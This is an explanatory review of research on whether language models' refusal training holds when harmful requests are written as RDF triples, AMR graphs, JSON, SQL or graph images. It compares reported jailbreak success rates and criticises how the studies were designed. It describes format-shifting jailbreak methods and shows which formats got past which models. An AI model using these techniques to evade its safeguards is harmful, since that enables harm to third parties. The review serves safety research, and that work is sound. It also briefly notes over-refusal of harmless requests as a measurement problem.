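# Requests written as RDF, knowledge graphs and other structured data, and whether language models' safety training covers them

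## Safety training, and how a request can be written as data

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies that offer these models as assistants then train them further to decline harmful requests, such as help with a burglary. In most of the examples used for this further training, someone asks for something in ordinary sentences, and the model learns whether to help or decline. But a request can also be written as a list of three-part statements, a network of named things, a database query or a data file, and language models can often read these forms too. Researchers have asked whether a model that refuses a request in plain English still refuses it when it is written as structured data.

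Safety training follows pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to help with such a request anyway. A format-shifted request keeps its meaning but is written as something other than ordinary sentences. Only some format-shifted requests work as jailbreaks.

### What the two kinds of training cover

Developers build a model in stages. The longest by far is pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict text of almost every kind. Most companies keep the mix of text secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), from sources that included crawled material and a large store of academic PDFs. The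 models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. Post-training followed, on instructions, conversation, and problems in maths and coding. The larger model took about 56 days to train, including 47 for pretraining and its extensions.

Collections of computer code add a good deal of structured data to this mix. Developers have commonly trained models on code and natural language together since 2020, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the big public collections, which spans 619 programming languages. The part used to train the largest StarCoder 2 model held about 36 gigabytes of SQL, the usual language for querying databases, in 4.5 million files. The collection also included JSON and YAML, two common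 formats for data files, and files in the Web Ontology Language, which builds on the RDF standard described below. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files in these three formats that were longer than 512 lines, because long data files are repetitive. StarCoder 2 is a specialist model for code, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions for commercial assistants, but a model with a broad pretraining mix has very likely processed some data files.

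Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining. Developers typically collect judgements, from people or from another model, about which answers to a request are better, and adjust the pretrained model towards the preferred ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this training as prone to overfitting because it uses relatively limited data. An overfitted model learns the particular patterns in the examples rather than the rule behind them.

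### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of what can follow from this imbalance. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails. Under "competing objectives", the training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse, and a prompt can make the model comply by exploiting that conflict. Under "mismatched generalization", an input falls outside what safety training covered but inside what pretraining covered, so the model can understand and respond to it without the training to refuse taking effect. Structured data could plausibly cause the second kind of failure.

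Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way to write any file as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it in pretraining, but they thought safety training was unlikely to include such unnatural text. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and labelled the answers by hand. When the requests were in plain English, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. When both the requests and the answers were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%.

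The effect was much smaller when only the request was in Base64. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests, and Claude again answered none. On a set of 32, 9% is three requests and 3% is one, so the evidence is thinnest for the part of the experiment closest to the question of input format. Wei and colleagues also listed other abilities that safety training had probably not explored, including producing output in unusual formats such as JSON. JSON is structured data, but this example concerns the format of the answer rather than the request.

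Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not fix the problem and might make it worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, could not follow instructions in Base64, but GPT-4 could, with fewer safeguards than it had in English. Safety training has to cover each new ability that a larger model gains, and they concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

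Wei and colleagues presented this account as a hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so they could confirm it only indirectly, by building prompts on its principles and seeing whether they worked. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. The idea has persisted. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues
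 describe the failure of safety to carry over between inputs with the same meaning as a key mechanism behind jailbreaks. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues report that safety often does not extend beyond the linguistic formats in the training examples. Other researchers look for a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates refusing from complying.

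To test the hypothesis on structured data, a researcher needs a format that the model can read and that preserves the request. Keeping the request intact in such a format is harder than it looks.

### Triples, graphs and the other formats

The Resource Description Framework, or RDF, is the web's standard for stating facts in a form that programs can exchange. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) first recommended it as a standard in 1999 and recommended version 1.1 in February 2014, according to Dublin Core, a metadata initiative. The next version became a candidate standard in April 2026.

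The basic unit of RDF is the triple, a statement made up of a subject, a predicate and an object. Among the informal examples in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), one triple states that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa, and another that Leonardo da Vinci created it. The painting is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, which links them. A set of triples forms a graph, with subjects and objects as nodes and predicates as the arrows between them. In a real RDF file, most of these names are web-style identifiers, which let different databases refer to the same painting.

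W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) sets out what such a graph means, and a few of its rules matter a great deal for requests:

- An asserted triple is a claim that something is true, and a graph makes all of its asserted claims together.
- A graph is a set, so the order of its triples carries no meaning.
- A predicate relates exactly two things. Anything that ties three or more together needs a detour through an extra node.

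A knowledge graph is a network of entities joined by named relations. *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing models against government guidelines, defines it as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of entities and every edge in E has the form (v₁, r, v₂), in which a relation r from a fixed list links entity v₁ to entity v₂. Each edge is a triple, and RDF is one of several ways to store a knowledge graph.

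RDF is abstract, so putting a graph in a file or a prompt requires choosing a serialisation, which is a way of writing structured data as text. JSON and XML are widely used serialisations for all kinds of data, and RDF has its own, such as Turtle, N-Triples and JSON-LD. W3C's primer explains that different ways of writing down a graph yield exactly the same triples, so the choice makes no difference to RDF software. But a language model receives the characters, which are quite different in Turtle and JSON-LD even when the graph is the same, so safety training might cover one format and miss the other.

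Query languages are formal languages for requesting content from a database. SQL is used for databases made of tables, and W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* is the standard for RDF. A query describes a pattern, with variables for the unknown parts. According to W3C, a SPARQL SELECT query returns the values that fit the variables, an ASK query returns yes or no, and a CONSTRUCT query builds a new graph from the result.

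Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a format from linguistics that records who does what to whom in a sentence, as a graph with one root. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, designed it so that sentences with the same basic meaning would get the same graph. For example, "The boy destroyed the room" and "the boy's destruction of the room" share one. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) gives five differently worded sentences with the same graph. AMR drops tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, and it does not separate real events from imagined ones. Annotators also do not fully agree on how to convert a sentence into AMR. Banarescu and colleagues scored the overlap between graphs on a scale up to 1. Four experts averaged 0.83 against an agreed version for newswire sentences, while newly trained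 annotators reached 0.71 against one another on sentences from the web. A test that gives a model a request in AMR therefore uses a conversion that careful readers might have done differently.

### One request in three forms

Take a harmless request:

> Could you tell me how to bake rye bread in a home oven, step by step?

In the informal notation of W3C's primer, its content might become four triples:

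```
<baking> <has product> <rye bread> .
<baking> <takes place in> <home oven> .
<baking> <is described by> <instructions> .
<instructions> <are divided into> <steps> .
```

And as a small JSON object:

```
{
  "task": "baking",
  "product": "rye bread",
  "equipment": "home oven",
  "output": "instructions, step by step"
}
```

All three versions include the rye bread, the oven and the instructions, but not all of them make a request. A sentence can be used to ask for something, but an RDF triple can only be used to state something. Under RDF's rules, the four triples state that some baking produces rye bread, that it happens in a home oven, and that instructions for it exist and have steps. These statements could be true or false, but none of them is a request. Adding a triple that says a user wants the instructions would only add another statement, although a helpful reader might treat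 it as a request, as people often do with "I'd like some tea". RDF 1.2 still provides no way to ask for something, although it allows a triple to mention a claim without asserting it, so that a graph can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell while leaving open whether it is.

Other losses are less obvious. The triples record that the instructions have steps, but if someone listed the steps themselves (mix the dough, let it rise, bake it), further triples would be needed to record their order. Baking the dough at a certain temperature for a certain time involves several things at once, and RDF can express that only by linking each of them to a node for the event, such as "baking" in the example. JSON handles both more easily, because its lists keep their order and its objects can nest. But its keys have no built-in meaning. The key "output" looks like a request to anyone used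 to configuration files, but in another program it could label a record of something already finished.

AMR and query languages can express questions and requests. An AMR graph can mark an imperative or a yes-no question, and it represents "What did the girl find?" by putting a special concept, amr-unknown, in place of the thing found. A SPARQL query could use a variable for the steps of a rye-bread recipe. Formally, though, the query is a request for data already in a database, so it differs from a sentence used to ask somebody for an explanation.

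A researcher who turns a request into triples therefore has to tell the model separately what to do, most simply by adding an instruction in ordinary language beside the data. If the model complies, its safety training may have failed because of the graph format or because of the instruction's wording. A fair comparison would use the same instruction with the same content written in plain sentences.

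### Three uses of a knowledge graph

Papers on jailbreaks use knowledge graphs for three quite different jobs, and a reader who goes by titles can easily mix them up.

*GraphAttack* (He and Wang, 2025) converted harmful requests into AMR, RDF and JSON knowledge graphs and gave these to the models with an instruction to act on them. Jin and colleagues used a knowledge graph to store fragments of earlier jailbreak prompts, which language models turn into new test scenarios in ordinary prose. The model under test never receives a graph, so their average success rate of 82% is for role-play prompts in English. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a graph for defence. The graph stores facts, which the system uses to write warnings that it places alongside a user's request.

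Only graphs as input bear directly on whether refusal survives a change of format.

### Counting refusals and harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines. Neither rate means much unless you know who scored the answers and how many tries each request got. Wei and colleagues tested 32 requests. The best single method on GPT-4 got answers to 94% of them, and the best on Claude v1.3, a different method, got answers to 84%. When they counted a request as answered if any of 28 methods worked on it, both figures rose to 100%.

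Wei and colleagues read the answers themselves. Most later studies use a judge model, a language model that scores whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can affect the results more than any other factor. In a study by He and Wang, several judges scored the same answers. The attack success rate for GPT-3.5 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 46% with a judge built on GPT-4 and 97% with Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content). A ten-point difference between two formats tested in different papers is therefore hard to interpret, because changing the judge alone can shift the rate by about 50 points.

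The two rates also do not add up to 100%, because a harmless answer may be a refusal or may show that the model did not understand the request. Wei and colleagues separated these cases by sorting answers into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, compared with 34% for GPT-4, but it refused only 6%, and the other 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4's answers to requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, were also mostly unclear (62%), with 16% on-topic and 22% refusals. The low rates of on-topic answers in these two cases therefore do not show that safety training had carried over.

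Scoring answers by phrase matching can overcount successful attacks. Jin and colleagues classed an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry" or "As a language model", and as a violation otherwise. A confused reply that contains none of these phrases therefore counts as a successful attack.

Testing a model with a harmless request in the same format helps distinguish these cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this control in Base64, which suggests that it didn't understand the encoding. The control can also reveal over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request wrapped in role-play, but it also refused a harmless one in the same wrapping, apparently because it had learned to refuse the form regardless of content. A model that refused every request written as a graph would also get a perfect score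 on harmful requests, but it couldn't help with harmless ones in that format.

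## What happened when requests were written as RDF triples and meaning graphs

He and Wang's *GraphAttack*, a preprint from April 2025, appears to be the only published study that has tested whether models refuse requests written in RDF. Nearly everything known about triples and safety training therefore comes from its tables, some of which conflict with one another and with the paper's conclusions.

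The study tested five models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta. The harmful requests came from four public collections: AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (330) and JBB-Behaviors (100). Parsers, programs that turn sentences into graphs, produced an RDF version and an AMR version of each request. Each prompt went to a model once, and nobody revised the prompts that failed.

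He and Wang tried each format with and without an instruction to write the answer as computer code. They also gave GPT-4o and Claude the graphs as images, since both models accept image input. They scored the answers with a judge model built on GPT-4, the guard model Llama Guard 2, and a procedure called Intention Analysis. The figures below come from the GPT-4 judge unless otherwise noted.

### RDF against AMR

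On AdvBench, GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen gave harmful answers much more often when requests were written as RDF text, with no instruction to write code, than when the same requests were written as AMR. The rates were 78% for RDF and 33% for AMR with GPT-4o, 51% and 14% with Claude, and 87% and 16% with Qwen. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 1% for RDF and 45% for AMR.

The other collections show a similar split. This table gives each model's attack success rate averaged over the four collections, with each collection counted equally:

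| Model | RDF | RDF, answer as code | AMR | AMR, answer as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 65% | 37% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65% | 60% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 53% | 47% | 57% |

Without the code instruction, RDF scored higher than AMR in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and collection. Four of the six exceptions involve Llama, and the other two are GPT-4o on HarmBench and HEx-PHI. With the code instruction, RDF scored higher in 11 of the 16. He and Wang describe RDF as consistently ahead across most combinations, which is fair for Claude but much too strong for Llama.

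The instruction to write code raised the AMR score in all 16 combinations, by 2 to 35 points. With RDF, the instruction raised GPT-4o's scores, made almost no difference to Claude's, slightly lowered Qwen's, and raised Llama's AdvBench score from 1% to 79%.

Llama's jump is the oddest result in the paper. A score of 1% looks like near-perfect refusal, but He and Wang did not report refusal rates, and a model that merely described the graph would score just as low. The two formats also differ in a way that could matter here. In AMR's usual bracketed notation, the harmless instruction "Bake the bread" looks like this:

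```
(b / bake-01
   :mode imperative
   :ARG0 (y / you)
   :ARG1 (b2 / bread))
```

The second line marks the sentence as a command. The study wrote its RDF as XML, where a comparable fragment might be:

```
<rdf:Description rdf:about="#baking">
  <ex:product rdf:resource="#bread"/>
</rdf:Description>
```

RDF can only state things, so perhaps Llama treated the AMR graph as a task and the RDF graph as a set of facts until the code instruction gave it a task. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the other three models answered so many RDF prompts without that instruction.

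The low AMR scores of Claude and Qwen are also ambiguous. Safety training may have carried over better to AMR, the parser may have garbled more of the requests, or the models may have read AMR less well. JBB-Behaviors includes a harmless counterpart for every harmful request. These counterparts could have served as a control, but the paper gives no results for them.

### The 87% headline

The highest success rate was 87%, against Qwen2.5 72B on AdvBench, with requests written as RDF and no instruction to write code. With the instruction, the rate was 86%. Qwen2.5 72B is openly available, and the highest rate against a proprietary model was 85%, for GPT-4o. The paper's abstract, however, reports rates of up to 87% against leading commercial models and attributes them to the code instruction.

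A bigger problem is how the main results combine the formats. The main table has one GraphAttack column, which gives a single figure for each model on each collection. A separate breakdown by format covers four of the five models (GPT-3.5 is missing), so 16 of these figures can be checked. All 16 equal the highest score among the formats for that model and collection. The highest score came from RDF in 12 cases, six with the code instruction and six without, and from AMR with the code instruction in the other four. The column therefore shows what an attacker would get by knowing in advance which format works best on each model and collection. For GPT-4o and Claude, each figure is the best of eight options, counting images.

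This affects the comparison with other jailbreaks, such as CodeAttack, which places a request inside a computer program. He and Wang ran CodeAttack in a single configuration. Across the 16 combinations, the main GraphAttack column averages 60% and CodeAttack averages 54%. If the format is fixed as RDF with the code instruction, GraphAttack averages 55%, about one percentage point above CodeAttack. RDF without the instruction averages 40%.

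The most serious gap on the question of format is that the study lacks a plain-sentence baseline. He and Wang write that the models robustly rejected the ordinary versions of their prompts, but none of their tables shows how often. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the 78% or the 51% came from writing the request as RDF.

The nearest substitute in the paper is PAIR, a jailbreak in which another language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language. On AdvBench, PAIR succeeded 13% of the time on GPT-4o and 11% on Llama. The original wording probably succeeded no more often than these deliberate rewordings, so something about the RDF prompts very likely weakened GPT-4o's refusals. The evidence is much weaker for Claude, on which PAIR succeeded 48% of the time, against 51% for the best graph format. PAIR also beat the best graph format on the other three collections. By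 this judge's scores, writing a request as a graph was no more effective on Claude than rephrasing it in English.

### Three scores for the same prompts

The scoring method can change these conclusions, most of all for Llama's results on RDF alone. On AdvBench, the result was 1% according to the GPT-4 judge, 14% according to Llama Guard 2, and 99% according to Intention Analysis. On the other collections, the same three methods gave 0 to 2%, 15 to 26%, and 98 or 99%.

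Intention Analysis is an odd choice of scoring method, because other researchers designed it as a defence, a two-stage process that is supposed to help a model resist jailbreaks. He and Wang reason that a model's behaviour under this process can show how vulnerable it is. If the defence worked, success rates should fall. Yet in the main tables, GraphAttack's scores under Intention Analysis equal or exceed those under the GPT-4 judge for every model on every collection. The method may have counted any answer that was not a refusal. In that case Llama's scores of 99% under Intention Analysis and 1% under the GPT-4 judge could both be accurate, because the model would have rarely refused and rarely produced anything harmful. The paper doesn't describe the scoring in enough detail to tell, so the Intention Analysis figures are best left out of any estimate of harm.

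The other two methods, Llama Guard 2 and the GPT-4 judge, agree better. For RDF alone on AdvBench, Llama Guard 2 gave 76% for GPT-4o, 45% for Claude and 73% for Qwen, all within 14 points of the GPT-4 judge's figures. It also put RDF ahead of AMR in 12 of the 16 combinations without code, and the four exceptions were all Llama's. The contrast between Llama and the other models therefore appears with either judge.

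Comparisons with ordinary rewording are less reliable because they depend on the judge. Llama Guard 2 scored PAIR at only 16% on Claude for AdvBench, while the GPT-4 judge scored it at 48%. The graph formats did far better than rewording on Claude according to Llama Guard 2, but not according to the GPT-4 judge.

Newer models still have this problem. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) covered 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate was 22.6% when each answer counted as either a success or a failure. A four-level scale that also recorded partial leaks of harmful information showed that this figure understated the models' vulnerability.

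### The 106 coding requests

He and Wang also picked out 106 AdvBench requests that ask for harmful code, such as scripts for breaking into systems, and scored the answers separately. A GPT-4 judge rated each answer from 1, a full refusal, to 5, complete working code. They do not state which rating they counted as a success.

| Model | RDF | AMR | JSON knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 69% |
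| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 | 86% | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 1% | 24% |

Claude had the lowest GraphAttack score on all four collections in the main table. In these results, however, it gave harmful answers to 86% of the RDF prompts, while GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen gave almost none.

The two sets of results cannot both be right if they were measured the same way. These 106 requests make up about a fifth of AdvBench, so if GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 1% of them, its score on the whole collection could not exceed 80%, even if every other request succeeded. The paper reports 85% for GPT-4o with RDF and the code instruction, and Qwen's 86% is too high for the same reason. The prompts may have differed, or the coding scale may have been stricter. He and Wang note that many answers contained no substantive code, which would lower scores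 on a scale that rewards working programs. A detailed description of a harmful plan could then count as a success in the main results but a failure here.

The RDF and AMR graphs came straight from the parsers, but the method for the JSON graphs also swapped in synonyms, euphemisms and technical terms. The high scores in the JSON column therefore reflect changes in both format and wording, and the wording could account for most of the effect.

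### Text against images of the same graphs

Drawing the graphs as pictures usually made the attacks less successful. Researchers He and Wang compared text and image versions on GPT-4o and Claude, using two graph formats and four collections of requests, with and without the code instruction. The image version scored lower in 30 of the 32 comparisons. On AdvBench, using RDF without the code instruction, Claude's score fell from 51% to 8% and GPT-4o's fell from 78% to 66%.

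The paper reports an average decrease of 35% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude, but averaging all the comparisons in its table gives a decrease of about 10 points for GPT-4o (21% of its text score) and 20 points for Claude (63%). The paper also cites Intention Analysis scores as evidence of a drop, but these are probably mislabelled, because the image columns include results for Llama and Qwen, which the paper describes as unable to process images. On AdvBench, those numbers are close to the AMR text scores from Llama Guard 2, so they may be AMR results under the wrong heading.

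He and Wang think the models have stronger safeguards for images. The models may also have had trouble reading the pictures, and again there is no harmless control to test this. Other studies have had different results, partly because they tested different models.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FC-Attack*, turned 50 AdvBench requests into flowcharts and found that models were generally safer with text than with images. They drew each request in three layouts and counted a success if any layout worked. The success rate was at least 90% on Gemini 1.5 and three open models, but only 30% on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5. *FC-Attack* suggests that GPT-4o and Claude had more up-to-date safety training for images, which is compatible with what *GraphAttack* found. That training can't have been very thorough, though, because using a different font in a simplified flowchart raised Claude's rate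 to 28%.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) did not use graphs, but it comes closer to isolating the effect of the image. Moving the whole instruction from text into an image, without changing its meaning, raised the attack success rate by 11.6% on average.

*StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on knowledge graphs and somewhat newer models. It tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 requests shown as images of graphs, with up to three tries each and GPT-5 judging the answers. It also included the baselines missing from *GraphAttack*. On average, the original requests in plain text succeeded 28% of the time, reworded text 52%, the reworded text shown as a picture 53%, and the graph images 92%.

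Format explains only part of the rise from 28% to 92%. Rewording alone accounts for 24 of those 64 points. A good deal of the remaining 40 comes from selection, because Luo and colleagues revised the graphs according to how three test models responded and kept only those that succeeded. All three test models were also among the six in the final results. Luo and colleagues did not test the same graphs as text, so their results cannot show whether the graph structure or the picture mattered more.

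In their smaller experiments, cutting graphs from about 40 nodes to five or fewer lowered the success rate by 30 to 74 points, depending on the model. With the simplest graphs, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 43% of the time, compared with 38% for reworded text. That comparison uses different subsets of requests, but it suggests that a small graph adds little and that size or elaboration matters more. Sharply reducing the image resolution also cut success by 44 to 68 points, so a model can easily look safe because it cannot read the graph. Showing the reworded text as a picture lowered Claude's rate of harmful answers from 55% to 29% but raised a Qwen model's from 49% to 70%. Claude was more resistant to images than to text in all three of these graph and flowchart studies, but models in general show no such pattern.

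No later study appears to have repeated the RDF or AMR text tests on models released in 2026. The closest is *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its collection of 47,524 attacks includes 8,267 flowchart images, but a flowchart image is a poor substitute for a file of triples. *StealthGraph* (2026) uses a knowledge graph only to generate harmful requests in ordinary language.

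### Does safety weaken as requests move away from ordinary language?

He and Wang conclude that safety training becomes less effective as a request's form moves further from natural language. They regard AMR as closer to language than RDF, and attribute the difference to how safety training affects a model's layers. Claude's results fit this account well because RDF scored higher than AMR on all four collections, with and without the code instruction. Qwen's results also fit it when there is no code instruction.

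Llama does not fit the idea, since it almost never gave a harmful answer to RDF alone but did so for nearly half of the AMR prompts. On the coding requests, GPT-3.5 also scored higher with AMR than with RDF, and three models scored close to zero with both. The image results also count against the idea if a picture of a graph is further from ordinary language than its text. The study has no results for ordinary sentences, which would be the starting point of the scale, and no measure of how far a format is from language.

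GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to between 29% and 87% of requests written as RDF, depending on the model and collection. Their safety training in early 2025 did not make them refuse such prompts reliably. For GPT-4o, rewording the requests scored low, so the RDF prompt itself was probably part of the reason. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the triples and how much from the accompanying instruction.

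All the RDF text in the study was written in XML, so the results may not apply to RDF in other formats. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the format matters. It put the same harmful words into several data formats and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the Llama model in *GraphAttack*. The model refused much less often than with prose when the words were in JSON, YAML, TOML (another format for configuration files) or S-expressions (a notation of nested brackets), but not when they were in XML. AMR's notation also uses nested brackets, so Llama's high score on AMR and tiny score on RDF could have more to do with brackets and XML tags than with meaning graphs and triples.

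## Query languages and data formats compared

In 2024 and early 2025, three other groups tested a wider range of formats than *GraphAttack* did, including SQL and ordinary data files. Some formats worked better as jailbreaks than others, which suggests that safety training is not simply limited to ordinary prose. On some models, the success of two structured formats differed more than that of a structured format and plain English.

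### Twelve layouts in 2024

*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve ways of laying out text, including graphs, trees, tables, JSON and XML. The study put all 520 AdvBench requests into each layout, sent them to six models and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. Each request stayed in ordinary words inside a partly blank structure that the model had to fill in, so the study tested placing a request inside a format more than translating it into that format.

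GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 37.7% of the requests in the graph layout, 5.4% in JSON and none in XML. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 90%, 60% and 21%. Claude 3 Opus did so for about 1% of the graph requests and none of the JSON or XML ones. No model gave harmful answers more often in JSON than in the graph layout, or more often in XML than in JSON.

The zero for XML is hard to reconcile with *GraphAttack*, in which GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 78% of the same 520 requests when they were written as RDF in XML syntax. The judges differed, and the versions of GPT-4o may have too, but such a large gap suggests that XML tags alone don't determine whether a model refuses. The file's content and the accompanying instruction probably matter more.

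### Six formats on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful comparison of query languages with data formats. They had another language model, DeepSeek V3, rewrite each of 159 HarmBench requests in a given format up to ten times. A request counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. A model trained for HarmBench judged the answers, and a separate classifier counted refusals.

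The formats included Protocol Buffers, which programs use to exchange records, and Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j. Cypher is the closest any of these studies came to a query over a knowledge graph. These are the results for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Format | Use | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences, one try | | 0.6% | 99.4% |
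| YAML | data | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| XML | data | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| JSON | data | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| Protocol Buffers | data | 27.7% | 57.2% |
| Cypher | queries | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| SQL | queries | 88.7% | 7.9% |

The success rate is a share of requests, while the refusal rate is a share of individual prompts and so depends less on the ten tries. The refusal rate shows the same split, with Claude refusing most prompts in every data format and few in either query language.

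Refusals only partly explain YAML's low success rate. Claude refused 57% of the YAML prompts, but a large share of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Yoosuf and colleagues point out that a prompt can also fail because the rewriting made it incomprehensible. They don't report results for harmless requests in the same formats, which would have shown how often that happened.

Filters outside the model may also have contributed to the 99.4% refusal rate for plain sentences. Yoosuf and colleagues reached Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many companies' models. OpenRouter, the company hosting the model and the developer could each apply filters, and a plain request blocked by a filter would look much like one refused by Claude. Some of the gap between plain sentences and SQL could therefore come from filters missing the SQL requests instead of from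 a failure of safety training.

Other models showed a smaller gap or none. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 62% of the requests in JSON and 96% in SQL. On Llama 3.2 90B the rates were 79% for JSON and 77% for SQL, and on the 3B version they were 84% and 87%. Combining a change of format with other changes generally raised success rates further, both here and in *StructuralSleight*.

### Does it matter that a query asks for something?

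Yoosuf and colleagues think JSON requests got past Claude and GPT-4o less often than SQL requests because JSON appears in earlier collections of jailbreak prompts, so safety training may have included it. This is plausible but can't be checked, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their safety data secret. For it to explain the results for YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers as well, training on JSON would have to carry over to those formats but not to SQL. Yoosuf and colleagues do suggest that safety training carries over less well between formats with very different syntax.

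One of their own experiments makes the explanation look incomplete. They had language models invent two new notations, Sylph and Symlogix, and defined each one in the prompt. Neither could have been in Anthropic's safety training, yet Claude refused 84% of the Sylph prompts and 72% of the Symlogix prompts. The success rates were 9% and 23%, close to those for the data formats. SQL's absence from the safety data, if it was absent, therefore can't be the whole reason for its 89% success rate.

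Another possible reason is that a query requests content, such as the rows about rye bread in a table of recipes, whereas a data format like JSON is for recording it. Pretraining data contains many queries, some followed by their results, so a model might routinely continue a query with "results" of its own. It would then need less prompting from an instruction in ordinary language, which is the part of the prompt that safety training is most likely to cover.

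This would explain why both query languages scored above 80% on Claude while all four data formats stayed below 30%. But the contrast in purpose is weaker than it sounds, because the JSON prompts also asked for something. They were schemas, which describe the fields a file should have, and the model had to supply the content. The explanation also predicts that SQL would have an advantage on Llama, but it had almost none. Yoosuf and colleagues report that the 90B model sometimes responded to SQL by repeating a hyphen, so its SQL score may be artificially low, but they mention no such problem with the 3B model.

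*Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence against a simple advantage for queries. It tested a method called QueryAttack on 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, using AdvBench requests in nine styles: SQL, web addresses, and seven programming languages including Python and Java. The prompts also explained the notation in ordinary language. A GPT-4 judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

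The choice of style made little difference to the average harmfulness rating on Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and a preview version of GPT-4. It did matter on Llama 3.1 70B, but in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. That model refused SQL and web addresses more often than the other styles, although these are the only two of the nine designed for requesting content. Zou and colleagues suggest that both read more like natural language and so trigger the existing safeguards more easily.

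The advantage of query languages is large on Claude 3.5, clear on GPT-4o, and missing or reversed on several other models. Its cause is unknown. SQL can both store and retrieve records, so a cleaner test would keep the syntax fixed and change only the purpose, but none of these studies ran one.

### QueryAttack's success rates

Zou and colleagues reported two rates for each model, one for whichever style worked best on it and one that counted a success in any style:

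| Model | Best single style | Any style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (preview) | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 74% |

Even the lower figure benefits from hindsight about which style works best, as the main results of *GraphAttack* do.

OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, did better. Zou and colleagues tested it on only 50 requests to save money, and half of the requests succeeded in at least one style. With so few requests, chance alone could move that rate by about 14 percentage points either way. Zou and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may help. They also built a defence that has the model restate a query in plain language before answering.

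### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Counting a success on any of several tries can turn a low rate into a high one. Suppose each try has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance of at least one success in *K* tries is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

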